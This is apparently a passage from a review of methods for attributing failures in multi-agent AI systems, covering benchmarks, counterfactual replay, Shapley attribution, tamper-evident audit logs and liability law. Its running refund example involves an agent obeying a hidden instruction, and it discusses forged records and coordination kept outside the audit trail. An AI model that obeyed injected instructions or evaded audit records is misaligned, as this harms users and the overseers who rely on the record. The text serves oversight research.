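Researchers usually define the responsible step with a version of the but-for test. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a step a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action and rerunning everything after it would have turned the failure into a success. The responsible step is the earliest decisive error. Like other but-for tests, this definition can miss causes when a failure is overdetermined. If an agent reads the wrong invoice and also uses the wrong exchange rate, correcting either mistake alone still gives a wrong total, so the run may contain no decisive error.

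### Judges that read the transcript

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs labeled with the responsible agent and step. The runs come from multi-agent systems, some designed by hand and others assembled by an algorithm. Language models judged which agent and step were responsible, reading the transcript either all at once or one step at a time. The best accuracies were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 sometimes did worse than simpler baselines.

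Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agents per run for the hand-crafted systems. A GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.8% of these runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so in most runs it picked the right agent but the wrong step.

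Newer methods are better at finding the step that caused the failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5 both as a plain judge and with a graph of how the parts of a run influence one another. Jin and colleagues train a small network to rank the steps using the internal activity of a language model that reads the transcript. The two studies used nearly the same runs.

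| Method | Right step, algorithm-generated systems | Right step, hand-crafted systems |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole transcript | 27% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading the whole transcript | 46% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 with an influence graph | 55% | 29% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |

The labels are open to dispute. For another benchmark, experts first labelled failed runs independently, then settled the uncertain cases together. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) puts their initial agreement on the responsible step at 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that disagrees with such a label may have found another step whose correction would also have prevented the failure.

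### Failures with a known cause

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, avoids this problem by creating the failures. Its developers exactly replayed the first part of a successful run, injected one error and let the agent continue. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with known causes, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and covering text, images and video. Jin and colleagues tested several methods on 1,251 of the text runs:

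| Method | Right step |
|---|---|
| Pick a step at random | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole transcript | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 64% |
| ReCast, trained on other runs from this benchmark | 91% |

A high score on this benchmark may not require causal reasoning, because the wording of a step can reveal that an error was injected. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that processes the words of one step at a time, so it cannot detect that a step contradicts an earlier one. The benchmark includes two text systems that record the agent's reasoning. The classifier used only that reasoning and found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system and in 95% of the other's 3,276 runs. GPT-4.1 read whole transcripts and found the faulty step in 59% of the same 311 runs.

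In that first system, the benchmark's developers injected errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the agent recorded no further reasoning once the run resumed. Naming the last step with recorded reasoning was therefore right in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the later steps also contained plausible reasoning. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. The audit did not cover ReCast, but ReCast learned from the same kind of labels, so its 91% may partly measure how well it recognises injected text.

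On a benchmark that contains both injected errors and errors that agents made by themselves, a similar one-step classifier found 66% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%, respectively. The two groups also cover different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a tool's score on injected errors isn't a reliable guide to how well it will help debug real failures.

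### Running the agent again from a chosen step

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, reruns the agent to test what would have happened if a step had gone differently, which a judge that only reads the transcript has to guess. It treats the run as a structural causal model in which each step has three variables: the state the agent decides from (its instructions, tools and the conversation so far), the action it chooses, and the result the tool returns. A final variable scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The language model serves as the equation for each action, and the randomness in its choices is treated as an exogenous variable.

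The tool offers five interventions on a step:

| Intervention | What it does | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Has the agent choose again, with nothing else changed | Let it decide about the refund again |
| Change the action | Forces a particular action | Make it refuse the refund |
| Change the observation | Replaces a tool's result | Alter the order record it looked up |
| Change the context | Edits the history the agent sees | Delete the hidden instruction |
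| Change the policy | Switches to another model from that step on | Let a different model decide |

Attribution is based on resampling, which measures how much the outcome depended on the agent's choice at a given step. To test a step, the tool keeps all earlier steps unchanged, has the agent choose again, and lets it continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the failure rate with the actual run, which failed. It also calculates a confidence interval for each rate and each difference.

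To illustrate the calculation for the refund, suppose the agent obeys the hidden instruction in 40% of cases and always carries out what it decides. Suppose also that the developer runs the agent 20 times from each step, and the results happen to match these rates exactly.

| Step resampled | Improper refunds in 20 runs | Failure rate, with 95% interval | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 8 | 40% (22–61%) | 0.6 |
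| 2. Decide to refund | 8 | 40% (22–61%) | 0.6 |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 20 | 100% (84–100%) | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 20 | 100% (84–100%) | 0 |

Step 1, looking up the order, had nothing to do with the failure, yet its effect is as large as that of step 2 because an agent that restarts from step 1 also has to decide about the refund again. Any early step can show an effect for this reason, so we can't identify the cause from the size of the effect.

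Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. This is the last step at which deciding again might have prevented the failure. The rule correctly picks step 2 in the refund case and the middle step in an artificial three-step model where only that decision mattered.

Which step the rule selects can depend on how many times the developer runs the agent. Suppose that at step 3 the agent has a 3% chance of noticing its mistake and stopping. This will usually not happen in twenty runs, but it would happen in about 60 of 2,000. The developer would then see a small but clear effect at step 3, and the rule would select that step instead of step 2. Reporting the size of every effect alongside the selected step would make this switch easy to spot.

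Resampling also misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. If this agent always obeyed hidden instructions, resampling any of the four steps would show no effect, and the developer would need another intervention, such as deleting the instruction.

Resampling is closer to what Pearl calls doing (intervention) than to imagining (counterfactuals), because it draws new random factors for every later step, while his procedure for counterfactuals keeps those of the actual case. Shah suggests that using the same random numbers in both runs could isolate a step's direct effect, but says this is hard once the two conversations have diverged.

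### Two mistakes that cause a failure only together

Some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested this case with another artificial model, in which the outcome is bad only if both of two steps go wrong and a third step is irrelevant. The published total implies that each of the two steps has a 30% chance of going wrong when the agent chooses again:

| Steps held at their actual, mistaken actions | Probability of failure |
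|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| One of them | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The two mistakes together raised the probability of failure by 0.91. Testing one step at a time counts part of this effect twice. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second step lowers it from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7, which brings the total to 1.61. The point-of-commitment rule doesn't help here because it would pick only the second step.

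The Shapley value divides the whole 0.91 between the two mistaken steps. Each contributes 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it is added first and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.455. Shah's program, which estimates the shares from random samples, gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost nothing, for a total of 0.909.

This validation is entirely synthetic, and real agents are harder to analyse. Calculating the Shapley value involves fixing some actions while the agent reconsiders others, which can produce incoherent runs. For example, the agent might decide against the refund at step 2 and then issue it at step 3 because that action was fixed. The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of steps. For a ten-step run, testing every group of steps 20 times would take about 20,000 runs, so Shah uses a sample of the orders in which steps can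 be added to a group.

Experiments with replayed runs show that a single mistake often doesn't make a run fail. *VERSE* (2026) reports that only 1,382 (36%) of the 3,868 faults injected into 297 successful runs caused a failure. Two faults at once caused failure in 81% of runs, but this could be because the faults interacted or simply because the run had two chances to fail. A judge that finds a mistake in a transcript may therefore not have found the cause of the failure.

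### Correcting a step, or imagining the correction

Instead of letting the agent choose again, an investigator can give it a better action, or just ask a language model what would have happened. These methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Resample a step | Might this agent have avoided the failure by choosing again here? |
| Replace a step with a corrected one | Would a better action here have prevented the failure? |
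| Carry out the correct actions from this point on | Was the task still recoverable? |
| Ask a model to imagine the change | What does the model predict would have happened? |

The first two differ when an agent always obeys hidden instructions. Letting the agent choose again would not prevent the refund, but forcing it to refuse would.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) takes the third approach, using tasks graded by the final contents of a database. It defines the decisive step as the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. If no such change exists, the failure counts as an omission.

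*AgenTracer* trained a model with 8 billion parameters on labels made by replaying failed runs with corrections and injecting faults into other runs. The model outperformed much larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18% on Who&When. Jin and colleagues list its scores for naming the step as 37% on algorithm-generated systems and 21% on hand-crafted ones. The trained model reads transcripts of new runs without replaying them, so its answers are predictions.

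*CausalFlow* tests up to three corrections for each step and labels the step responsible if any of them leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%, but it re-executed the corrected runs only on a set of programming problems, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted that the correction would have worked. A simpler method, in which the model revises its whole answer, repaired 80% of its failures on the programming problems, compared with CausalFlow's 41%, but it made larger changes and did not identify a responsible step.

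DoVer is a method for systems in which one agent directs others. It uses the log to form a hypothesis about what caused the failure, then tests the hypothesis by editing a plan or message at a saved checkpoint and resuming the run.

A corrected run may also succeed by luck, because agents sometimes recover on a second try. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this by using the agent's original action as a placebo. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The same agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from the original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 28% of the time. At that rate, at least one of three useless corrections would succeed 62% of the time, so a rule like CausalFlow's could easily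 blame an irrelevant step.

In one of their examples, an agent handles a customer's claim for late deliveries. It issues the refunds but sends an incomplete email. Thirteen models diagnosed the failure, and four of their proposals show how much the results varied:

| Model | Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
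| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Changing either of two steps could rescue this run, so a benchmark that accepts only one step would have marked a useful diagnosis as wrong. Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as other models most often but ranked eighth at repairing runs.

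A model can be better at diagnosing failures afterwards than at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45 when it knew that a run had failed, but +31 when it had to watch the same runs as they happened and could intervene once. It tended to intervene too early, often by having the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. Canale and Soulis tested three other models in both roles and found no significant difference between the two roles for any of them. One of the three scored slightly higher when it watched the runs live.

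Asking a model to imagine the counterfactual takes fewer resources than rerunning the agent, and it works even when nobody can restore the agent's environment. A2P, for example, prompts a model to go through Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction. With GPT-4o, it identified the right step in 47.5% of Who&When's algorithm-generated runs and 29.3% of its hand-crafted ones. GPT-4o identified only 6.9% on the hand-crafted runs when it simply read the transcript, so the structure of the prompt evidently helps. But these scores measure agreement with human labels, and nobody runs the imagined correction to check it.

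### Does a replay match the original run?

Replay gives better evidence only if the restored run starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored each one five times, and compared the results with the live run.

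| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies that disagreed with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies that diverged from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored copies were identical, but they were often all wrong. A program typically takes its random numbers from a sequence fixed by a starting value, called a seed. The live run had already used part of this sequence, but the snapshot did not record how much. Each copy therefore started from the beginning of the sequence, and different tool calls failed than in the live run. Saving the position in the snapshot solved the problem, as did rebuilding each state by replaying the earlier steps with the same seed.

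The final grade was the same in every run because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so an investigator who compared only the outcomes would have missed that the runs diverged. The divergence might have been harmless, since Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a real agent does. But an agent that gives up after one failed call could easily end with a different result.

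A restore can miss other parts of the state too. In a second environment, restoring a copy of the database files had no effect at first because the program kept using an old version in memory, without giving an error message.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history:

- **Run the counterfactual.** Restore a state from the middle of the run, change only the part of the history that the explanation blames, and let the same agent continue. An estimate without such a run is acceptable only if the method has passed tests against cases where someone did run it.
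- **Measure the replay.** Restore the state without any change to the history, and report how often the result matches a separate reference run. Comparing restored copies with one another is not enough.
- **Match the measurement to the claim.** A claim about exactly what would have happened requires identical continuations with the same random numbers. A claim about probabilities requires repeated runs whose results agree with the live system's within a margin chosen in advance.
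- **Test the check itself.** Show that it would detect a difference if there were one.

They found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay, DoVer and Who&When Pro. Canale and Soulis meet part of the standard because their software replays the earlier actions before each intervention and checks that every tool result is identical to the original. This is much easier in their simulated office than in a real one.

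Exact replay is especially difficult with hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is very small, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But Shah gives a general reason to expect such differences: rounding errors vary with how a provider groups requests for processing, and they can change the model's output even when randomness is turned off.

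A developer who uses a hosted model may therefore be able to make only probabilistic claims, which take many runs to support. For example, estimating a failure rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 runs for each of the two histories, the original and the changed one.

Replaying a run is also harder when the agent's tools have real effects. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, because repeating a real refund would send the money again. To investigate the support agent, its developer would need a stand-in for the payment system. If the stand-in approved refunds that the real system would have rejected, the developer could blame a step that made no difference.

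## Audit records and legal findings of fault

A replay can only test the events in its record. If someone has deleted a message from the record of a failed run, or added one that nobody sent, even a perfect replay can identify the wrong step as the cause. The risk is greatest when several companies supplied the agents, since each has a reason to dispute the record and may control part of it. Even a complete record would not establish fault, because an agent can cause harm without doing anything wrong and can break a rule without causing harm.

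Du and Chen designed their auditing system, Audita, for both problems. They intend it for factories and warehouses where AI models control fleets of robots. After an accident there, the robot's manufacturer, the AI developer, the factory's operator and the insurer may blame one another.

### From signed messages to causes

In Audita, each command from one agent to another is a message with five parts: its author, its content, the earlier messages the author is acting on, the effect the command should have, and a digital signature. The links to earlier messages supply the arrows of the causal graph, so an investigator doesn't have to infer them afterwards. But the graph therefore depends on the agents' own statements about why they acted.

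At regular intervals, the system condenses the latest messages into a short code and publishes it. Each code also covers the one before, so if anyone changes or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the published codes. Certificate Transparency logs use the same technique. The operator, the suppliers and the insurer can all sign each code, which stops any one of them from rewriting the record alone. The record of a complete incident takes up about 118 kilobytes.

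An investigator first defines the outcome, for example that a robot came within half a metre of a person. The analysis then has four steps:

1. **Verify the messages.** Separate those that pass every check from those that fail one, and list any that other entries refer to but that are missing. Use only the verified messages as evidence of causes.
2. **Check that each command took effect.** Drop any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
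3. **Grade the rest.** Apply Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause and give each cause a degree of responsibility. A required command that nobody sent has its own variable, so an omission can be a cause.
4. **Replay.** Remove each proposed cause and run the incident again. Report the cause only if the probability of the outcome falls by at least a margin chosen in advance.

The second step changes how preemption is treated. If Suzy and Billy were agents in such a system, this step would drop Billy's reads, because nothing he read contributed to the theft. Suzy's acts would then have a degree of responsibility of 1, instead of the 1/2 that Du and Chen's formula gives when Billy stays in the model. The replay could confirm this only if it excluded or blocked Billy, who would otherwise steal the key himself.

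Missing messages make a verdict less precise. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause an accident, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and someone deletes the record of the second. The investigator can no longer rule out that the first command was the only cause, so Audita reports that command's degree of responsibility as between 1/2 and 1. Deleting evidence can raise the upper bound on an agent's responsibility, but it can't raise the lower bound if all of the agent's own messages pass verification.

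### Breaking a rule without causing harm

Audita's verdict has four parts, which Du and Chen take from the law of negligence. In one of their examples, two planning agents each propose an unsafe command, and the second also skips a required review. Only the first agent's command takes effect, and an accident follows. The verdict on the second agent is as follows:

| Part | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
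| Duty | Did a rule apply to this agent? | Yes, it had to have its command reviewed |
| Breach | Did the agent break the rule? | Yes, it skipped the review |
| Causation | Did its command contribute to the accident? | No, its degree of responsibility is 0 |
| Harm | What damage did the accident do? | The recorded injury or loss |

A report that names a single culprit cannot express this finding, because it must either omit the skipped review or blame the agent for an accident the agent did not affect.

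It is also common for an agent to contribute to harm without breaking a rule. Suppose a sensor detects a person entering a robot's path, and a supervising agent fails to send the stop command that its rules require. The robot continues to follow an earlier command and hits the person. The earlier command and the missing stop command are both but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, but only the supervisor broke a rule. Audita treats an agent as culpable only if the agent broke a rule and has a degree of responsibility above 0, so it clears whoever sent the earlier command.

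An investigator must be able to check each rule using only the messages the agent sent and received. For example, a rule might require an agent that combines other agents' answers to do so in a declared way.

### How well Audita did in tests

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language models solving school mathematics problems as a team. A planner assigned the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers injected faults and collected 145 failures. They then measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones:

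| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole transcript | 0.589 |
| Testing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without its rules | 0.408 |
| Audita with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

Audita did slightly better without the right answers because a solver may follow every rule, reason consistently and still get a problem wrong. The version with the answers counts such honest mistakes as breaches, while the "correct" degrees do not.

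Those degrees come from Du and Chen's definition, under which an agent is responsible only if it broke a rule and its action was a cause. The comparison therefore favours a method that is given the rules. Without them, Audita did worse than the Shapley value. The judge also had to name one culprit, so it could not match an answer with two culprits. With the weakest of three models, the Shapley value beat Audita even when Audita had the rules, by 0.041 to 0.111.

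Du and Chen report that a solver and the aggregator were joint causes of 95% to 98% of failures, although their counts for the three sets of cases (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 98%, 91% and 95%. This finding also depends on the rules. The aggregator had a duty that, if met, would have prevented most of the failures, so its breach counts as a cause alongside the solver's mistake. A team without such a duty might have far fewer joint causes.

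The second test used CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated robot accidents that Du and Chen built. Audita made no errors on the benchmark's five main types of case, while the judges' average errors ranged from 0.303 to 0.343 and the Shapley value's was 0.452. But the researchers had planted the causes of the accidents in a simulator that behaves identically every time. Their code for calculating the correct answers was separate from Audita but used the same definitions. The perfect score therefore shows that Audita implements those definitions correctly, but it doesn't show that Audita would be right about a real accident.

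CulpaBench draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of the accidents was overdetermined. Its preemption cases are also easier than the stolen key case, because when the replay removes the command that did the damage, the cancelled command stays cancelled, so no backup takes over.

The results for accidents without a culprit are more informative about the judges. In 300 simulated accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no agent contributed. Audita blamed nobody, but the judges named someone in every run, even with "NONE" offered as an answer in their prompt. In another 74 cases, a robot struck a maintenance worker because an agent failed to send a required stop command. Unless the prompt listed that agent as a candidate, the judges blamed an innocent one in 67% to 100% of runs. Du and Chen's main model was Qwen 2.5 72B, from 2024, so a current model might do better.

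When the researchers forged messages in an unsigned copy of the record, the same analysis blamed an innocent agent in all 450 tests. With signatures, it rejected every forgery and its verdicts did not change.

But signatures can't determine which rules should apply. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the causal results stayed the same, but findings of culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases. An investigator therefore has to publish the rules with the verdict, just as they have to publish a ranking of what is normal.

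### What the record cannot settle

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- **Exact replay.** Investigators can run the same models again with identical results, which is difficult with hosted models.
- **A complete channel.** Agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility disappeared from the verdicts, though no agent received too much.
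- **Safe keys.** Nobody steals an agent's signing key.

Even when all three hold, insiders can make an innocent agent a but-for cause of harm. Audita can't prevent this, but it finds that agent culpable only if the agent itself broke a rule. It cleared the innocent agent in all 600 simulated incidents of this kind.

Du and Chen also prove a limit on any auditor, human or automated, that relies only on the record. They call a standard of fault sound if it always clears agents that followed their rules, and complete if it catches every wrong output that caused harm. No standard based only on the record can be both if agents sometimes make honest mistakes. Suppose an agent follows every rule but calculates the wrong temperature and ruins a batch of medicine. A sound standard must clear this agent, so it misses a wrong output that caused harm and is not complete. To catch the mistake, an auditor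 would need to know the right temperature, which means being able to do the agent's job.

Audita uses a sound standard, so it clears the agent. A person or company could still be at fault for choosing an agent that makes such mistakes, or for setting rules that failed to catch them. This is a possible reply to the owner of the medicine, who might object that clearing the agent leaves nobody at fault.

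Audita also becomes slow when many actions interact. Each additional candidate roughly doubles the time needed, from about one second for eight candidates to about a minute for fourteen.

### Harm that no single agent caused

*HANSARD*, the proposed forensic design mentioned earlier, addresses the problem that the agents under suspicion produce the record. A signature can prove who wrote an entry and that nobody altered it, but not that the record is complete. The design therefore places recording programs outside the agents' control at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message, writes to memory or delegates a task. The programs number their entries, so deleting one leaves a gap in the numbering, but an action that bypasses all five points leaves no gap because it was never recorded.

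Audita draws its arrows from the agents' signed citations, whereas *HANSARD* keeps an agent's account of its own reasoning as an exhibit and draws no arrows from it.

Its main worry is that a harmful act might be spread over interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. The but-for test would then clear them all. To reveal such cases, the design uses the comparison mentioned earlier, between removing the whole group and removing one agent at a time. It calls the result the synergy residual:

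synergy residual = [v(all agents) − Σ v(each agent alone)] / v(all agents)

Here v is how much the probability of harm falls when an investigator removes an agent or group and lets the others react. The table applies the formula to three agents whose combined actions made the harm certain.

| What the harm required | v(all agents) | v for each agent | Synergy residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
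| All three | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 |
| The first, and either of the other two | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two rows fit the intended reading, in which a high value points to the group and a value of 0 or below to individuals. This reading can mislead, as in the last row, where the residual is 0 even though the second and third agents were interchangeable. *HANSARD* acknowledges that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in such mixed cases. A high value does not prove bad intent, since companies often run spare agents for reliability.

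The design also limits what investigators may conclude from each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Strongest conclusion allowed |
|---|---|
| A story that fits the transcript | A hypothesis |
| A sealed record with proof that no numbered entry is missing | A description of what the system recorded |
| The same, plus counterfactual replays | A claim about causation |
| The same, plus independent records held by other organisations | A claim that names a responsible person or company |

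A company has to set up the necessary recording before an incident, because later work cannot replace missing records. If a search finds no cause, investigators may report only that they found none within the limits of the search, not that an agent is innocent. All this is still a proposal, since *HANSARD* describes an architecture but no working system or test results.

### What negligence law requires

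A claim in negligence requires both factual and legal causation. Courts usually decide factual causation with the but-for test, which the claimant must satisfy on the balance of probabilities. Legal causation limits liability further, for example by excluding consequences that are too remote. A structural causal model is mainly relevant to factual causation.

In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement in 2026 on unintended harm caused by AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects existing contract and tort law to govern most such cases. The final version also covers "material contribution to damage" in more detail. This approach sometimes allows a claimant to succeed by proving that a breach contributed more than negligibly to the harm. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability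 clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

A degree of responsibility depends on how many actions an investigator must change or hold fixed, not on how much each action added to the damage. In the polluted river example, the company that dumped 60 kg is not a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, although it supplied more than a third of the pollutant. A court that asked whether the company materially contributed to the damage could well reach a different answer.

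### Logs and presumptions in EU law

The EU's AI Act will require records, but not the kind that Audita keeps. Article 12, the Act's record-keeping rule, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The purposes of the logs include identifying risks and monitoring the system in use (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The rule doesn't require signatures, citations or proof that no entry is missing.

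Du and Chen describe this obligation as already in force. The Act itself is, but the logging rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some kinds of biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.

Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation also moves machinery to a list of products regulated mainly under their own safety laws, so the logging rule may not apply directly to many factory robots.

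The EU also considered making fault easier to prove. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and request evidence from AI providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree.

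Presumptions of causation do appear in the new Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and products that reached the market before that date stay under the old rules. The new directive counts software as a product. It does not require proof of negligence, but the claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A court makes some of these findings without full proof in the following situations:

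| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

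The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts had already moved towards using presumptions to establish causation. Mondaq's *Defective by design* reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that national courts could rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions to find that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus.

The third row of the table concerns the damage that such a defect typically causes, which is a matter of type causality. A causal model of the particular accident is therefore most useful for rebuttal. If a manufacturer replays the accident with the defect corrected and the same damage occurs, it has evidence that the defect made no difference. However, this but-for test can give the same result when the defect did cause the damage, if something else would have caused it otherwise. The court would have to decide whether the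 manufacturer has a defence in that case.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for injury, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for damage to data that they do not use for work at all. The company that lost its master key would have to rely on contract, negligence or another law.

The logs may also be deleted before anyone needs them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. *HANSARD* suggests keeping the published codes for years even after deleting the messages. Anyone with a copy of a message could then prove it was genuine, but the codes could not restore a message that everyone had deleted.

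### What a court could take from a causal model

A court could use a causal model as evidence of factual causation, particularly if the investigator had replayed the incident and the other side could check the record. The model could also narrow a dispute. For example, if both sides in the stolen-key case accepted what all three models have in common, the lawyers could focus on who decrypted the key.

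A court decides whether someone had a legal duty. Audita checks whether an agent follows rules registered in the system, and a company could register rules so lax that its agents would hardly ever break them. A court might find the company negligent for registering such lax rules. It would also have to decide which person or company is legally responsible for an agent's actions. *HANSARD* does not make that decision, but it would help by tracing each delegation back to whoever authorised it.

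A court also could not simply convert degrees of responsibility into damages, because they are not shares of a whole. Shapley values are shares, but the European Union's new directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others under national law, where a Shapley value might inform the argument. Showing that an outside attacker was half responsible does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim.

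In the United States, judges can also consider an expert method's error rate when deciding whether to admit evidence based on it. Audita scored perfectly on planted accidents, but its error rate on real ones is unknown because nobody has tested it on them.
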